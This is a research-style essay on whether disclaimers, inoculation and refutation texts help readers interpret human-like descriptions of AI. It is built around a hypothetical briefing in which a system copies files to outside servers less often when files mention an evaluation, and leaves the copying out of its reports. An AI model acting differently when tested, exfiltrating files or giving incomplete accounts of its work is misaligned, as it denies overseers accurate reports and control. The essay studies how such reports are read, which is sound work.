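"The model hid its intentions" is harder to label true or false than the headlines the fact-checkers sorted, because it combines an observation with an unproven interpretation. A reader who responds to a caveat by rejecting the whole sentence makes a new mistake, because they discard the observation too. Calling the sentence "shorthand" gives readers less guidance than a "false" tag, even if they remember it perfectly, because they can't tell from it which part to keep.

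The number of sentences a caveat must cover also matters. In the headline experiments, each headline had its own tag, so participants never had to work out which headline a tag was about. The caveat in the briefing must cover both "realised" and "hid", and in a longer report it might have to cover fifty such words across thirty pages. Even tags placed right before each headline did little good, so a single caveat much further away seems likely to do less. This is an inference from two weaknesses, early position and wide scope, which nobody has tested together.

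An early caveat might work better for AI than early tags did for headlines. People can stop paying attention to a headline once it is labelled false, but an official who reads that psychological words are shorthand still needs the rest of the briefing. The caveat is an instruction for reading those words, so an official who sees it first can apply it immediately instead of having to go back and reinterpret the text. If people interpret "hid" correctly the first time, they don't form a false belief that needs correcting.

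That argument depends on readers using the key. Marsh and Fazio's results suggest they often won't unless something prompts them at the right moment. A writer could get some of the benefits of both placements by explaining the convention at the start and adding a short reminder at the sentence most likely to mislead, but no study covered here tests that combination on descriptions of AI.

### Moving the caveat in the briefing

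Simply moving the briefing's opening line would be a poor test of timing. "The system is a neural network trained to predict text" makes little sense immediately after "hid its intentions", and a writer who moved it would naturally make it more specific. Any improvement might then come from the new wording. A fair test needs one caveat that works in all three positions, such as this:

> The phrase "hid its intentions" is shorthand. The system's reports left out the copying, but the laboratory has not established that the system planned to mislead anyone.

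Some officials would read this at the start of the briefing, others in brackets beside the phrase, and others as a separate note after they had finished the sentence. A further group would read no caveat. The studies of misinformation suggest the following results, all of them untested for descriptions of AI:

| Position of the caveat | Immediately after reading | One week later |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | Fewer officials infer a plan, if they recognise the phrase when they reach it | Little of the benefit remains |
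| Beside the phrase | Fewer officials infer a plan | Some of the benefit remains |
| After the sentence | Fewer officials infer a plan | At least as much remains as with the caveat beside the phrase |

An experimenter could test the feedback account by stopping some officials after "hid its intentions" and asking how likely it is that the system had a plan, before showing them the caveat. If the account is right, these officials should remember the caveat better than those who read straight on, and those most confident that the system had a plan should gain the most. If the question made no difference, feedback would be a poor explanation for any advantage of a late caveat.

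The experimenter should also check that the caveat has not made officials doubt the laboratory's observations. Brashier and colleagues measured "discernment", which is the average rating of true headlines minus the average rating of false ones. An equivalent for the briefing would be:

discernment = belief in what the laboratory observed − belief in what it has not established

Suppose the observation is that the system copied files less often when the files mentioned an evaluation, and the unestablished claim is that it planned to mislead its supervisor. Officials who see no caveat might rate the observation 80 out of 100 and the claim 60, so discernment, the difference between the two ratings, is 20. A caveat that changes the ratings to 80 and 40 raises discernment to 40. One that changes them to 60 and 40 leaves it at 20, because officials become more sceptical of the observation and the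 claim by the same amount.

Tags after true headlines increased belief in them more than tags in other positions did, which suggests that a late note can also help confirm a true claim. If the laboratory had confirmed the copying from the file log, the writer could say so after the sentence that describes it. This might help officials remember a week later which part of the briefing rests on evidence.

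A test of this kind would need many participants. In Tay and colleagues' experiment, the correction reduced reliance on the misleading claim by 0.89 standard deviations when it came afterwards and 0.73 when it came first. An experimenter would need about 610 people per position to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference of 0.16, or roughly 2,450 in total for three positions and a group without a caveat. The experimenter would need still more to allow for people who do not return after a week.

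## Can readers be prepared in advance to resist a misleading description?

The early tags in Brashier and colleagues' experiments marked a headline as false but did not explain how it might mislead people. Inoculation includes such an explanation. Before people see a misleading message, they read a warning that one is coming, a weak example of its argument, and an account of what is wrong with that argument. The name comes from vaccination, in which a weakened virus prepares the body for a stronger one.

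Preparing readers in advance, known as inoculation, helps them recognise manipulative messages, at least for a short time. Researchers disagree about whether it also makes people suspicious of accurate messages. The largest analysis suggests that it doesn't, but that analysis relies on experiments by the method's proponents. None of the research covered here tested inoculation on descriptions of AI.

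### Health beliefs that nobody questions

McGuire (1961), in *The Effectiveness of Supportive and Refutational Defenses in Immunizing and Restoring Beliefs*, studied beliefs that almost everyone accepts, such as that people should brush their teeth after every meal. He argued that people rarely hear arguments against such beliefs, so they feel confident but have no practice defending them. They are like someone who grew up in a germ-free environment and never built up resistance to disease.

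The experiment involved 168 American students and four health beliefs. Some messages gave two reasons for a belief, while others presented two arguments against it and refuted them in detail. Students then read an attack on the belief, which used either the arguments they had seen refuted or new ones. Agreement with the beliefs averaged 12.44 on a 15-point scale without preparation or an attack. An attack alone reduced it to 9.94.

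| What students read before the attack | Agreement after an attack with the refuted arguments | Agreement after an attack with new arguments |
|---|---|---|
| Reasons for the belief | (not applicable) | 10.54 |
| Arguments against it, with refutations | 12.16 | 9.96 |
| Both | 11.51 | 11.25 |

The refutations prevented 89% of the damage from the arguments they covered and almost none of the damage from new ones. Reasons for the belief gave little protection by themselves. Students who read both kinds of message lost about half as much belief to new arguments as they otherwise would have, but they had also read twice as much as the others.

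Among students who faced no attack, however, those who had read only reasons agreed most strongly with the belief, at 13.48. A researcher who measured only this agreement would have chosen a message that barely protected anyone against an attack. This is another reason not to judge a disclaimer by whether readers accept what it says.

*Sixty Years Later* (Fransen, Mollen and colleagues, 2023) repeated the first inoculation experiment, which McGuire had run with Papageorgis. Two to seven days after their preparation, the 679 students in the analysis read an attack on their beliefs about antibiotics and education. Preparing students with refuted counterarguments again protected their beliefs better than giving them supporting reasons or no preparation. But Fransen and colleagues excluded anyone who didn't already hold the beliefs firmly. Many officials probably have no firm belief about whether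 an AI system can form intentions, so the result may not apply to them.

### From single claims to techniques

McGuire's refutations each addressed particular arguments. Later researchers tried to prepare people for techniques, which are ways of misleading that work on many topics. For the government briefing, inoculation against a claim would address the idea that this system planned to deceive its supervisor. Inoculation against a technique would teach officials to recognize when a writer describes what a system did and then adds a motive without ruling out other explanations. If this worked, it would also help them with the next briefing, about a different system.

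In *Psychological inoculation improves resilience against misinformation on social media*, Roozenbeek, van der Linden and colleagues (2022) tested this approach with five videos, each about 90 seconds long. The videos covered emotionally manipulative language, incoherent arguments, false choices between two options, scapegoating and personal attacks. Each warned viewers about misinformation, explained its technique and showed harmless examples, such as an incoherent argument from the cartoon *Family Guy*.

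In six experiments, 6,464 Americans watched either one of these videos or one about freezer burn. They then rated ten invented social media posts, each of which appeared at random in a manipulative or a neutral version. The researchers measured how well people distinguished the two versions:

| What participants judged | Advantage of the inoculation video, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Whether the post used the technique | 0.28 to 0.68 |
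| Whether the post was trustworthy | 0.10 to 0.44 |
| Whether they would share it | 0.10 to 0.34 |

The videos helped people recognise a technique more than they changed what people trusted or said they would share. The effect was even smaller outside the laboratory. Roozenbeek and colleagues ran two of the videos as advertisements on YouTube and, within 24 hours, asked some viewers to name the technique in a single headline. Across 22,632 responses, viewers recognised techniques about 5% more often than similar users who had not seen a video. This was just below the smallest effect the researchers had decided in advance would be worth noticing. But each view cost only about five cents, so a small benefit could still justify the expense.

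Recognising a technique is also different from judging whether a statement is true. According to one of the YouTube headlines, an airline's treatment of its passengers would make readers "tear up". The correct answer was "emotional language", whether or not the airline had treated them kindly. In a similar test about AI, officials could score well by spotting words like "hid" and "realised" without considering the evidence.

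### Better judgement or more suspicion?

People can reject more misleading reports because their discernment (also called discrimination) has improved or because they now doubt everything. The second change is a shift in response bias, a general tendency to accept or reject statements whether or not they are true.

Suppose an official judges 100 sound reports about AI systems and 100 misleading ones, and then reads some inoculating material. The table shows two possible results:

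| | Sound reports accepted | Misleading reports accepted | Discrimination (d′) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 80 | 40 | 1.09 |
| After, with better judgement | 80 | 20 | 1.68 |
| After, with more suspicion | 60 | 20 | 1.09 |

The last column uses a standard measure from signal detection theory, which grew out of work on radar operators deciding whether a blip was a plane:

d′ = z(share of sound reports accepted) − z(share of misleading reports accepted)

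Here z converts a share into a position on a bell curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. A study that counted only misleading reports would find the same improvement in both cases, with the number accepted falling from 40 to 20. But the more suspicious official also rejected 20 more sound reports and is no better at telling sound reports from misleading ones.

Subtracting one share from the other gives the right answer in this example, but not always. Someone who accepts 95% of sound reports and 70% of misleading ones might become more suspicious and accept 71% and 29% instead. The gap grows from 25 points to 42, even though d′ stays at about 1.1. Roozenbeek and colleagues measured discernment by subtracting average ratings, which has the same weakness, as does the measure suggested earlier for the briefing.

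*Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News* (Modirrousta-Galian and Higham, 2023) used signal detection to reanalyse five published studies of two inoculation games, *Bad News* and *Go Viral!*, in which players practise the techniques of misinformation by creating and spreading it themselves. The reanalysis measured how well players told true news from fake, on a scale from 0.5 (guessing) to 1 (perfect). In one study, 96 players of *Bad News* improved from 0.73 to 0.75, which could be due to chance, but their bias towards calling news false rose clearly, from 0.07 to 0.24 on a scale where 0 is neutral.

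In the largest study, with 13,564 players, discrimination did improve, from 0.88 to 0.91, but the change in bias was more than twice as large in standard deviations. In a study of *Go Viral!*, discrimination rose from 0.86 to 0.89, but it also rose from 0.84 to 0.86 in the control group. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham concluded that, when the true and false items were comparable, the games mainly made people more sceptical of all news. *Mixed News about the Bad News Game* used new data and reached much the same conclusion.

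*A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation* (Simchon, Zipori and colleagues, 2025) is a much larger reanalysis, combining 33 experiments with 37,025 participants in total. Both games and videos made people better at telling misinformation from reliable information, without making them more suspicious in general. Lewandowsky and van der Linden, two of the scientists who developed modern inoculation, took part in the study.

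This is stronger evidence about the average effect than the earlier reanalysis, but it may not settle the dispute. The psychologist Tom Stafford points out in *Helping people spot misinformation* that all 33 experiments came from the inoculation researchers' own group. If the experiments shared a flaw, such as false items with unrealistically obvious warning signs, adding more of them would not remove it. Stafford also cites a study by Hoes and colleagues as independent evidence that inoculation increases suspicion, but that study did not test inoculation.

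In *Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism*, Hoes, Aitken and colleagues (2024) tested fact-checks, media literacy tips and news coverage of misinformation with 6,127 people in three countries. In the United States and Poland, these reduced belief in true claims as well as false ones, while the effects in Hong Kong were mostly not significant. The effects in the United States had disappeared a week later. The findings are more relevant to general caveats, such as "check what it tells you", than to inoculation. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham describe research by Clayton and colleagues in which a general warning about misleading information lowered belief in both true and false headlines.

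Some of the suspicion may come from the experiments themselves. *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, a consensus statement from the American Psychological Association, notes that people can become more sceptical when a study shows them more false items than true ones. They may have learned that most of the items are false. Inoculation also does not always make people more suspicious of true statements. In *Psychological inoculation strategies to fight climate disinformation across 12 countries*, one treatment made people slightly better at spotting false statements against climate action but left their judgements of true statements practically unchanged.

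### Fading and boosters

An official may read a briefing weeks before deciding on a contract, so it matters how long any protection lasts. Maertens, Roozenbeek and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological booster shots targeting memory increase long-term resistance against misinformation*, ran five experiments with 11,759 people. One used a text about false claims that scientists disagree on the causes of climate change, another used *Bad News*, and three used a video about emotional language. Some participants also received a booster eight or nine days later. The table shows the advantage over people who received no inoculation, in standard deviations:

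| Format | Immediately | After 8 or 9 days | After 29 days, no booster | After 29 days, with booster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 0.74 | 0.38 | 0.28 | 0.48 |
| Game | 0.78 | 0.24 (not significant) | Not significant | Not significant |
| Video | 0.30 | (not compared here) | 0.23 | 0.25 to 0.44 |

The table shows how each format's effect faded, but it can't be used to judge which format worked best because the experiments measured different things. The text lost about half its effect in the first eight days. Repeating it seemed to help, but the difference between people who read it twice and those who read it once was not statistically significant. The evidence on videos is mixed. Maertens and colleagues write in their discussion that the effect of videos lost significance within two weeks, but in the experiment shown in the table it was still clear after 29 days.

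That experiment also compared three boosters. One group watched the original video again (0.25), another watched a reminder that misinformation is a threat (0.26), and a third watched a new explanation of how to spot emotional manipulation, without any warning (0.44). The threat reminder did little more than no booster, and did not even make people more motivated to resist misinformation. Across all formats, memory of the original material was the best predictor of lasting protection.

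These results suggest that a long report should explain more than once how a word like "wants" can mislead readers. This would probably help them more than a reminder every few chapters that such words are shorthand.

### What the usual disclaimer leaves out

The government briefing's opening caveat has little in common with inoculation:

| Part of inoculation | What the briefing provides |
|---|---|
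| A warning that something misleading is coming | A general note that words like "wants" are shorthand, with no mention of the inference they invite |
| A weakened example | None |
| A refutation | None. "Trained to predict text" does not explain why it would be a mistake to infer a plan |
| A later reminder | None |

The caveat about predicting text is closer to McGuire's supporting reasons. It gives officials an accurate account but doesn't prepare them for a description that seems to contradict it. If officials read the caveat and still concluded that the system had secret plans, that would not show whether inoculation works. Nor is the success of the YouTube videos evidence that the caveat works.

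In McGuire's experiment, combining supporting reasons with refutations gave the best protection against new arguments. *Processing of misinformation as motivational and cognitive biases*, a research review, describes a study in which people first read that scientists agree about climate change and later met a false claim that they don't. Inoculation largely preserved the benefit of the accurate message. The effect of a technical explanation of AI might likewise last longer if the writer also showed readers how a later description could mislead them.

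A writer who knows which sentence will mislead people can rewrite it, so inoculation makes more sense for descriptions the writer can't change, such as a quotation from the laboratory or newspaper stories that officials will read later.

### An inoculating version of the briefing

The briefing could keep its sentence about predicting text and replace the note on shorthand with this:

> Reports about AI often describe what a system did and then add a motive that nobody has tested. You will see an example below. Suppose a newspaper says that a driving app "took revenge" on a driver by sending her down a flooded road. Anyone can check the route and the flood, but the revenge is a guess, because an out-of-date map would have produced the same route. When you read that a system wanted, hid or realised something, it helps to ask what the testers saw and whether they ruled out other explanations.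 What they saw is worth taking seriously whatever the explanation, just as the flooded road was a problem whatever made the app choose it.

The first two sentences are the warning. The driving app is the weakened example, which few readers will find persuasive, and the out-of-date map is the refutation. The last sentence is meant to stop officials from dismissing the copied files along with the supposed intentions.

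The passage warns about a technique, so it should also help with descriptions of other systems, but officials might not recognise the technique when they read "hid its intentions". Maertens and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which inoculation against specific content had larger effects than inoculation against techniques. The writer could therefore add that the laboratory has not established that this system planned to mislead anyone. That sentence would protect officials against one claim, and the driving app might help them with others.

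The passage could still cause blanket disbelief, or a narrower problem in which officials reject every sentence that contains a mental word. They might then ignore an accurate warning about a dangerous system. To find out, an experimenter could show officials equal numbers of three kinds of report: plain observations, motives that testers had checked, and motives with no evidence behind them. A checked motive might be "the system realised it was being tested" in a report where the laboratory had tried many different hints and found the same change in behaviour each time. The pattern of answers would show what officials had learned:

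| What officials learned | Plain observation | Checked motive | Unchecked motive |
|---|---|---|---|
| To weigh the evidence | Accept | Accept | Doubt |
| To distrust mental words | Accept | Doubt | Doubt |
| To distrust all reports | Doubt | Doubt | Doubt |

Two thirds of these reports would be sound, so officials would have no reason to assume that most were misleading. A test that did not check officials' motives could not distinguish those who weighed the evidence from those who only reacted to words. The manipulative and neutral posts used with the videos leave a similar doubt about what viewers had learned.

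If officials learned to distrust mental words, practice might correct the habit. In *Feedback Exercises Boost Discernment of Misinformation for Gamified Inoculation Interventions*, Leder, Schellinger and colleagues found that exercises with feedback improved people's discernment after they had played inoculation games. Officials could judge a few reports of each kind, then learn which motives the testers had checked, but this would take far longer than reading a paragraph at the top of a briefing.

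## What must a correction contain to replace a misconception?

Inoculation prepares readers for a misleading claim before they meet it. Science teachers, however, usually have to correct misconceptions that many students already hold. One way to do this is with a refutation text, which states the misconception, says that it is wrong and gives the correct explanation.

Students who read texts that explicitly refute a misconception do modestly better on later tests than students who read similar explanations without the refutation. The research suggests that a correction should name the mistaken idea and give readers another explanation for whatever that idea explained. The disclaimer "The system is trained to predict text" does neither. With AI, the explanation is the hardest part to supply, because the cause of a system's behaviour may be unknown.

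### The three parts of a refutation text

A common misconception, which ECR Hub's *Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Refutation Materials for Promoting Conceptual Change* uses as its example, is that winter comes because the Earth is farther from the sun. A short refutation text on the subject might read:

| Part | Text |
|---|---|
| The misconception | Many people think that winter comes when the Earth is farthest from the sun. |
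| The statement that it is wrong | This is not the cause. The Earth is closest to the sun in early January, during the northern winter. |
| The explanation | The Earth's axis leans to one side. In January the northern half leans away from the sun, so sunlight reaches it at a lower angle and for fewer hours a day. The southern half leans towards the sun and has summer. |

An ordinary textbook passage, which researchers call an expository text, would contain only the last part.

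A correction can explain much less than this. *Refutation Text Facilitates Learning* (Schroeder and Kucera, 2022) gives the example of a text saying that many people believe the peregrine falcon is on the US list of endangered and threatened species, that this is not true, and that the last subspecies came off the list in 1999. This text corrects a single fact, while the text about winter gives readers a cause they can use to work out when Australians have summer.

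*The Nature of the Refutation Text Effect* describes an older theory of learning, in which people replace a conception when they are dissatisfied with it and find the new one intelligible, plausible and fruitful (it opens up further questions). In the government briefing, "trained to predict text" is intelligible and plausible, but it gives officials no reason to be dissatisfied with the idea of hidden intentions and doesn't help them work out when the system will copy files.

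### How the new idea wins

The most detailed account of what happens in a reader's mind is the Knowledge Revision Components framework, which Kendeou and O'Brien published in 2014. Butterfuss and Kendeou (2021), in *KReC-MD*, set out its five principles. Applied to the text about winter, they are:

1. **Encoding.** The idea that distance causes winter stays in long-term memory. A correction cannot erase it.
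2. **Passive activation.** Reading about winter brings the old idea to mind automatically, even if the reader knows it is wrong.
3. **Co-activation.** The old and new ideas must be active at the same time, because otherwise they never come into contact. A refutation text puts them in neighbouring sentences, where the reader can notice that they conflict.
4. **Integration.** The reader connects the two ideas in a single network of memory. After that, thinking of one tends to bring up the other.
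5. **Competing activation.** The mind has a limited amount of activation to share out, so whatever one idea gains, the other loses. Each causal link in the explanation, such as the one from the lean of the axis to the shorter days, draws activation towards the new idea.

On this account, the briefing's disclaimer is unlikely to compete well with the idea of hidden intentions. It comes two paragraphs before "hid its intentions", so officials may never have both ideas in mind at once. It also gives no cause for the copied files or the incomplete reports, so it can draw little activation away from the idea of hidden intentions. The petrol-soaked rags in the warehouse story, by contrast, gave readers another cause for the fire.

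Some direct evidence supports the emphasis on causes. In the doctoral thesis *Enhancing Memory Access for Less-Skilled Readers*, Smith (2013) found that less-skilled readers revised their understanding as fully as skilled ones when a text added causal information to an update.

A large statistical test gives less support to the idea that a correction needs a causal explanation. Danielson, Jacobson and colleagues (2024), in *The effectiveness of refutation text in confronting scientific misconceptions*, used software to score texts for causal cohesion, which depends on connecting words that mark causes, intentions and the order of events. Refutation texts that scored higher than their comparison texts had no greater advantage over them than other refutation texts did. But a text can contain many such words without explaining much. The comparison texts also had to cover the same information,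 so the quality of the explanation may have varied little within each pair. The result is therefore stronger evidence against adding words like "because" than against adding causal explanations.

### How much refutation helps

Schroeder and Kucera combined 44 comparisons from 33 studies, with 3,869 participants in total. They included only studies whose comparison text gave the same general information as the refutation text, so their result measures what the refutation adds to an explanation. The comparison groups may have learned a good deal too. Readers of refutation texts scored 0.41 standard deviations higher on average, with a margin of error from 0.30 to 0.51. If scores follow a bell curve, the average reader of a refutation text did better than about 66% of comparison readers.

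| Comparisons included | Number | Advantage, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| All | 44 | 0.41 |
| With an expository or scientific text | 30 | 0.36 |
| Texts within 10% of each other in length | 18 | 0.45 |
| University-level students | 30 | 0.33 |
| Test on the same day | 17 | 0.39 |
| Test after 8 days to a month | 13 | 0.43 |
| Test after more than a month | 2 | 0.56 |
| Journal articles | 36 | 0.45 |
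| Dissertations and theses | 6 | 0.11 |

The advantage among texts of similar length suggests that refutation texts don't work just by giving students more to read. Schroeder and Kucera also checked the subject, the reading level, the type of test and several other features, and only the type of publication made a reliable difference. That exception matters because, if researchers tend to publish their successes, the benefit looks larger in journals than it is. A standard correction for missing studies lowered the overall estimate to 0.28.

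A newer analysis by Danielson and colleagues, who searched harder for unpublished work, covers 71 articles, 18 of them unpublished, and 10,265 participants. Refutation texts increased accurate beliefs by 0.37 standard deviations and reduced inaccurate ones by 0.38. The advantage was 0.39 in published work and 0.31 in unpublished work, a difference that could be due to chance. The average benefit therefore seems to be between 0.3 and 0.4 standard deviations.

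Results vary widely around the average. Danielson and colleagues calculated that the effect on accurate beliefs in a new study could plausibly be anywhere from −0.53 to 1.26. They tested 26 features of the texts, readers and experiments, and none explained why some studies found larger effects than others. They suggest that the three-part structure itself produces the effect by bringing the old and new ideas together in working memory. This is possible, but failing to find other explanations is weak evidence for it, especially when many of the features varied in only a few studies. A refutation text about a new subject, such as AI, therefore needs its own test.

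These results mostly concern what people know. In the seven studies that measured attitudes, refutation texts changed attitudes by only 0.08 standard deviations, which could be due to chance. An official might learn from a refutation text that the laboratory has not established a plan and still feel the same way about the contract.

### Later tests and later texts

In a 2021 critical review, Zengilowski and colleagues questioned how far the success of refutation texts extends. According to Danielson and colleagues, nearly half of the articles reviewed dealt with a handful of topics, including Newtonian physics, evolution, vaccines and the seasons, and the evidence from delayed tests was mixed. Only 14% of the articles used designs without a pretest, which is a problem because a pretest can itself bring a misconception to mind and so help the refutation that follows. Danielson and colleagues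 mention a recent experiment that tested this directly. Participants who took a pretest did better, but refutation texts also beat expository texts among those who did not. That is reassuring for a briefing, since officials won't be tested before they read it.

Schroeder and Kucera's figures suggest that the benefit lasts, but they compare different studies with different delays. Mason and Geller (2025), in *Overcoming Science Misconceptions*, followed the same people over time. Their 95 undergraduates read about six misconceptions in science, three in refutation texts and three in expository texts. The two versions of each text were nearly identical, except that the expository version left out the statement of the misconception and its refutation. The table shows how often participants judged the misconceptions to be true:

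| | Before reading | Immediately after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refutation text | 61% | 21% | 29% |
| Expository text | 66% | 40% | 45% |

After two weeks, participants had gone back to some of the misconceptions, but the refutation still had a clear advantage. The explanation alone initially reduced belief in the misconceptions by 26 points, compared with 40 points when the text also included the refutation. A writer who has room for only one should probably keep the explanation.

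People who found a text surprising were more likely to give up the misconception, both immediately and two weeks later. Confusion made no reliable difference. Surprise also statistically accounted for part of the refutation texts' advantage. This fits the idea, discussed earlier with fact-checking tags, that people remember feedback better when it surprises them. But Mason and Geller did not control how surprised people were, so some other feature of the reader or topic might explain the link.

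An official also needs to be able to apply a correction when reading something else. *Knowledge transfer in the context of refutation texts* (2021) reports three experiments in which people read refutation texts and then other texts designed to bring the same misconceptions back to mind. The refutation reduced interference from the misconception when the second text followed closely. When the gap was longer, readers no longer transferred what they had learned, even though their answers to questionnaires had improved. An official could therefore pass a test on the briefing and still fall back on the misconception when reading a newspaper story about a "scheming" AI a month later.

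*Debunking*, a meta-analysis with 6,878 participants, found that corrections worked less well when people had come up with their own reasons supporting the misinformation. This suggests a limit on the earlier proposal to ask officials, before they see a caveat, how likely it is that the system had a plan. Asking for a number may be useful, but asking them to explain why the system might have had a plan could make the idea harder to correct.

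### False facts and mistaken categories

The psychologist Michelene Chi has argued that some misconceptions resist correction because people have put something in the wrong category. Many students, for example, think of heat as a substance that a hot pan contains, when it is a process in which energy moves from hotter things to colder ones. People infer facts about a thing from the category they put it in. A student who thinks of heat as a substance will interpret each new fact about it that way, and so can learn many correct facts and still believe that heat is a substance.

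Danielson and colleagues illustrate the difference with whales. Someone could learn that a whale's tail fin is horizontal and a fish's is vertical, and still think that a whale is a fish with an odd tail. But someone who learns that a whale is a mammal can infer that it breathes air and feeds its young on milk.

An official who says "The model wants to copy the files" could be making either sort of mistake. One official might mean only that the system will keep trying if something blocks its first attempt. If tests show that it gives up at once, this official has a false belief about one system, which a sentence reporting the tests could correct. Another official may have put the system in the same category as people, and so also expect it to resent being tested or become loyal to the department. Telling this official that the system feels no resentment would correct that expectation, but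 not the categorization that led to it and the others.

A mechanistic disclaimer is meant to get readers to class the system as a computer program rather than a person. But the most familiar programs, such as calculators and spell-checkers, work the same way whether or not anyone is testing them. An official who classed the system with those would make the wrong prediction about the copied files. The official needs a category for software that can pursue a goal through many steps and act differently in different settings, without having lived a human life. Few officials are likely to already have this category. Chi's argument implies that a writer would have to teach it first, which would take more than a sentence.

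The robot experiment described earlier gives this idea some support. Denying particular capacities changed children's ratings of those capacities much more than it changed where they placed the robot between human and machine. But the two measures differ in other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive.

Research on refutation texts gives little guidance on how to correct a category mistake. Butterfuss and Kendeou define a misconception as an individual belief. Danielson and colleagues sorted texts by scientific discipline and by whether the topic was controversial, which does not separate false facts from category mistakes. They note that deeply rooted concepts may need longer, more interactive teaching than a single text provides, but they left interactive teaching out of their analysis.

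Butterfuss and Kendeou propose that texts can change a broader belief by refuting several specific claims. For example, three documents that each refute a different claim about genetically modified crops, such as that they are reducing honeybee populations, might together weaken the general belief that such crops are harmful. A series of reports, each explaining a different AI system's behaviour without attributing a human motive to it, might work in the same way. Their proposal is theoretical, though, and "harmful" is a judgement about the crops rather than a category they belong to.

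### Evolution in the language of desire

The closest parallel to an accurate account of AI in human terms comes from biology. A teacher may say that bacteria "learned" to resist a drug because they "needed" to survive. In the scientific account, which doesn't require bacteria to want anything, a few happened to have a protective trait, the drug killed most of the others, and the survivors passed the trait on.

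In an experiment published in 2013, Legare, Lane and Evans told children aged five to twelve about animals that changed over generations. Some children heard that the animals changed because they wanted to, some heard that they changed because they needed to, and the rest heard an account based on natural selection. The language influenced which evolutionary ideas the children accepted and used afterwards.

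The experiment shows that a story about animals wanting to change can affect how children reason about natural selection, which involves no desire. It is weaker evidence about the effect of shorthand, because the stories gave different causes for the change. A child who repeated that the animals wanted to change had understood the story correctly. The briefing combines a loose word with a true technical statement. To test that combination in biology, an experimenter would have to explain natural selection correctly to all the children, then add "wanted" for only some of them. Adults may also differ from children, who are still learning what can have desires.

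It is fairly easy to write a refutation of the idea that animals evolve traits because they want them, since natural selection explains the same facts. Asterhan and Resnick (2019), in *Refutation texts and argumentation for conceptual change*, studied refutation texts on evolution, and Mason and Geller count their study among those in which the benefit lasted. A writer on AI has no equally well-established account to replace the claim that a system "wanted" something.

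### The briefing as a refutation text

A refutation text about the copied files needs a cause, which the original briefing does not give. Suppose that the laboratory investigated further and found one. The briefing's last two sentences could then become:

> The laboratory found that the system copied fewer files when the files mentioned an evaluation, and that its reports left the copying out. It has not established that the system realised it was being tested and hid a plan from its supervisor, and it does not know whether the system had a plan. The laboratory traced the difference in copying to the system's training. In practice tasks that mentioned an evaluation, an automatic check took away points for copying files to outside servers. Other tasks had no such check, and copying was often the fastest way to finish. The people who scored the reports preferred short ones that left out intermediate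 steps. When the laboratory retrained the system with the check in every task, the copying stopped. Until the supplier does the same, the department should expect the system to copy files in daily use.

The first sentence names the inference, and the rest of the first paragraph explains what the evidence does and does not support. The second paragraph gives a causal explanation of the behaviour that covers both the copying and the incomplete reports. It also gives officials a prediction, which "trained to predict text" did not. The text is much longer than the disclaimer it replaces, so this approach is practical only for the few sentences most likely to mislead.

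Danielson and colleagues found no sign that refutation texts commonly backfire, so it is less of a concern that naming the inference could plant a suspicion in people who had none, as suggested earlier. Who writes the refutation may matter more. Butterfuss and Kendeou describe an experiment by Van Boekel and colleagues in which readers revised their beliefs less when the refutation came from a source with low credibility. Officials would have reason to doubt this refutation if it came from the company selling the system.

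A more basic difference from the text about winter is that the system's training history is compatible with a plan, whereas the Earth's position in January is hard to reconcile with the idea that distance causes the seasons. Training might have produced the behaviour by producing a system that plans, just as a strict upbringing can explain why a child lies without showing that the child didn't lie. The rewritten briefing therefore says that the laboratory has not established that there was a plan, without ruling one out.

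Often the laboratory will not have found a cause, and can honestly say only that nobody yet knows why the system did this. The Knowledge Revision Components framework suggests that this explanation would compete poorly with one based on hidden intentions, because it has almost no causal links. Offering an untested mechanical explanation instead, such as "it was only imitating stories about AI in its training data", would replace one unproven cause with another. It would be better to list two or three possible causes and say what result would tell them apart, although nobody has tested whether this displaces a misconception as well as a single known cause does.

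Refutation also depends on an agreed correct answer. Butterfuss and Kendeou define a misconception as something inconsistent with the current scientific consensus, and Schroeder and Kucera included only studies that tested factual knowledge. They warn that understanding readers' existing beliefs may become more important as researchers apply refutation texts to subjects without a clear scientific answer. There is no clear scientific answer to whether an AI system can have intentions, so a writer who rejected the idea outright would be taking a side in a dispute. A narrower question is whether the laboratory's tests showed that the system had a plan in this case, and officials can settle that by looking at what the tests measured.

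## Why do people who know the right account still reason from the wrong one?

A reader can accept a refutation and still fall back on the idea it refuted. The Knowledge Revision Components framework predicts this because, under the framework, a correction never erases the old idea. Psychologists have found that an intuitive theory survives in the mind beside the scientific theory learned later, which they call coexistence.

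In one experiment, students who said that God can do many things at once misremembered stories about God as if God could do only one at a time. Their situation closely resembles that of someone who reads a disclaimer and then human-like prose. The way the stories were written probably caused part of the mistake, but studies of science learning suggest that old ideas also compete with new ones when there is no story. There is much less evidence about AI, but it suggests that knowing a speaker is an AI does affect how people understand what it says.

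### Stories about God

Several religions teach that God has no location and no limits on attention, but their followers also tell stories in which God listens, answers and helps. In *Conceptualizing a Nonnatural Entity*, Barrett and Keil (1996) tested which of these ideas people use when they follow a story.

Researchers asked students what God is like, or would be like if God existed. Of the 18 who completed both parts of the experiment, 17 said God could do several mental activities at the same time. None of the 16 who answered a question about location said God was in one place at a time.

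The students also listened to eight recorded stories of about 100 words each. In one, a boy swimming in a river catches his leg between two rocks and prays. God is answering another prayer elsewhere in the world, but "before long" pushes one of the rocks so that the boy can get free. After each story and a few unrelated questions, the students heard a list of statements and had about two seconds to say whether each had been in the story. Some statements were about plain facts, such as whether the boy was swimming alone. The right answer to the others was always no, because they added a human limit that the story had not mentioned, such as that God had just finished answering the other prayer when God helped the boy.

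Students were right about 86% of the plain facts but only 39% of the statements about God, which is worse than guessing. An official would be making a similar mistake if they could recite "it only predicts text" but remembered being told in the briefing that the system had planned to deceive its supervisor.

The parallel with AI is incomplete. The stories presented God as an agent with intentions, and the students' mistake was to add human limits. With AI, the concern is that readers will attribute intentions at all. *Attributes of God* (2016) found that people gave God more human psychological properties than bodily ones, so they can drop the human body from their idea of an agent and keep much of the mind. A technical description of an AI system could likewise lead readers to drop the body but still attribute much of a human mind to the system.

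### A supercomputer called Uncomp

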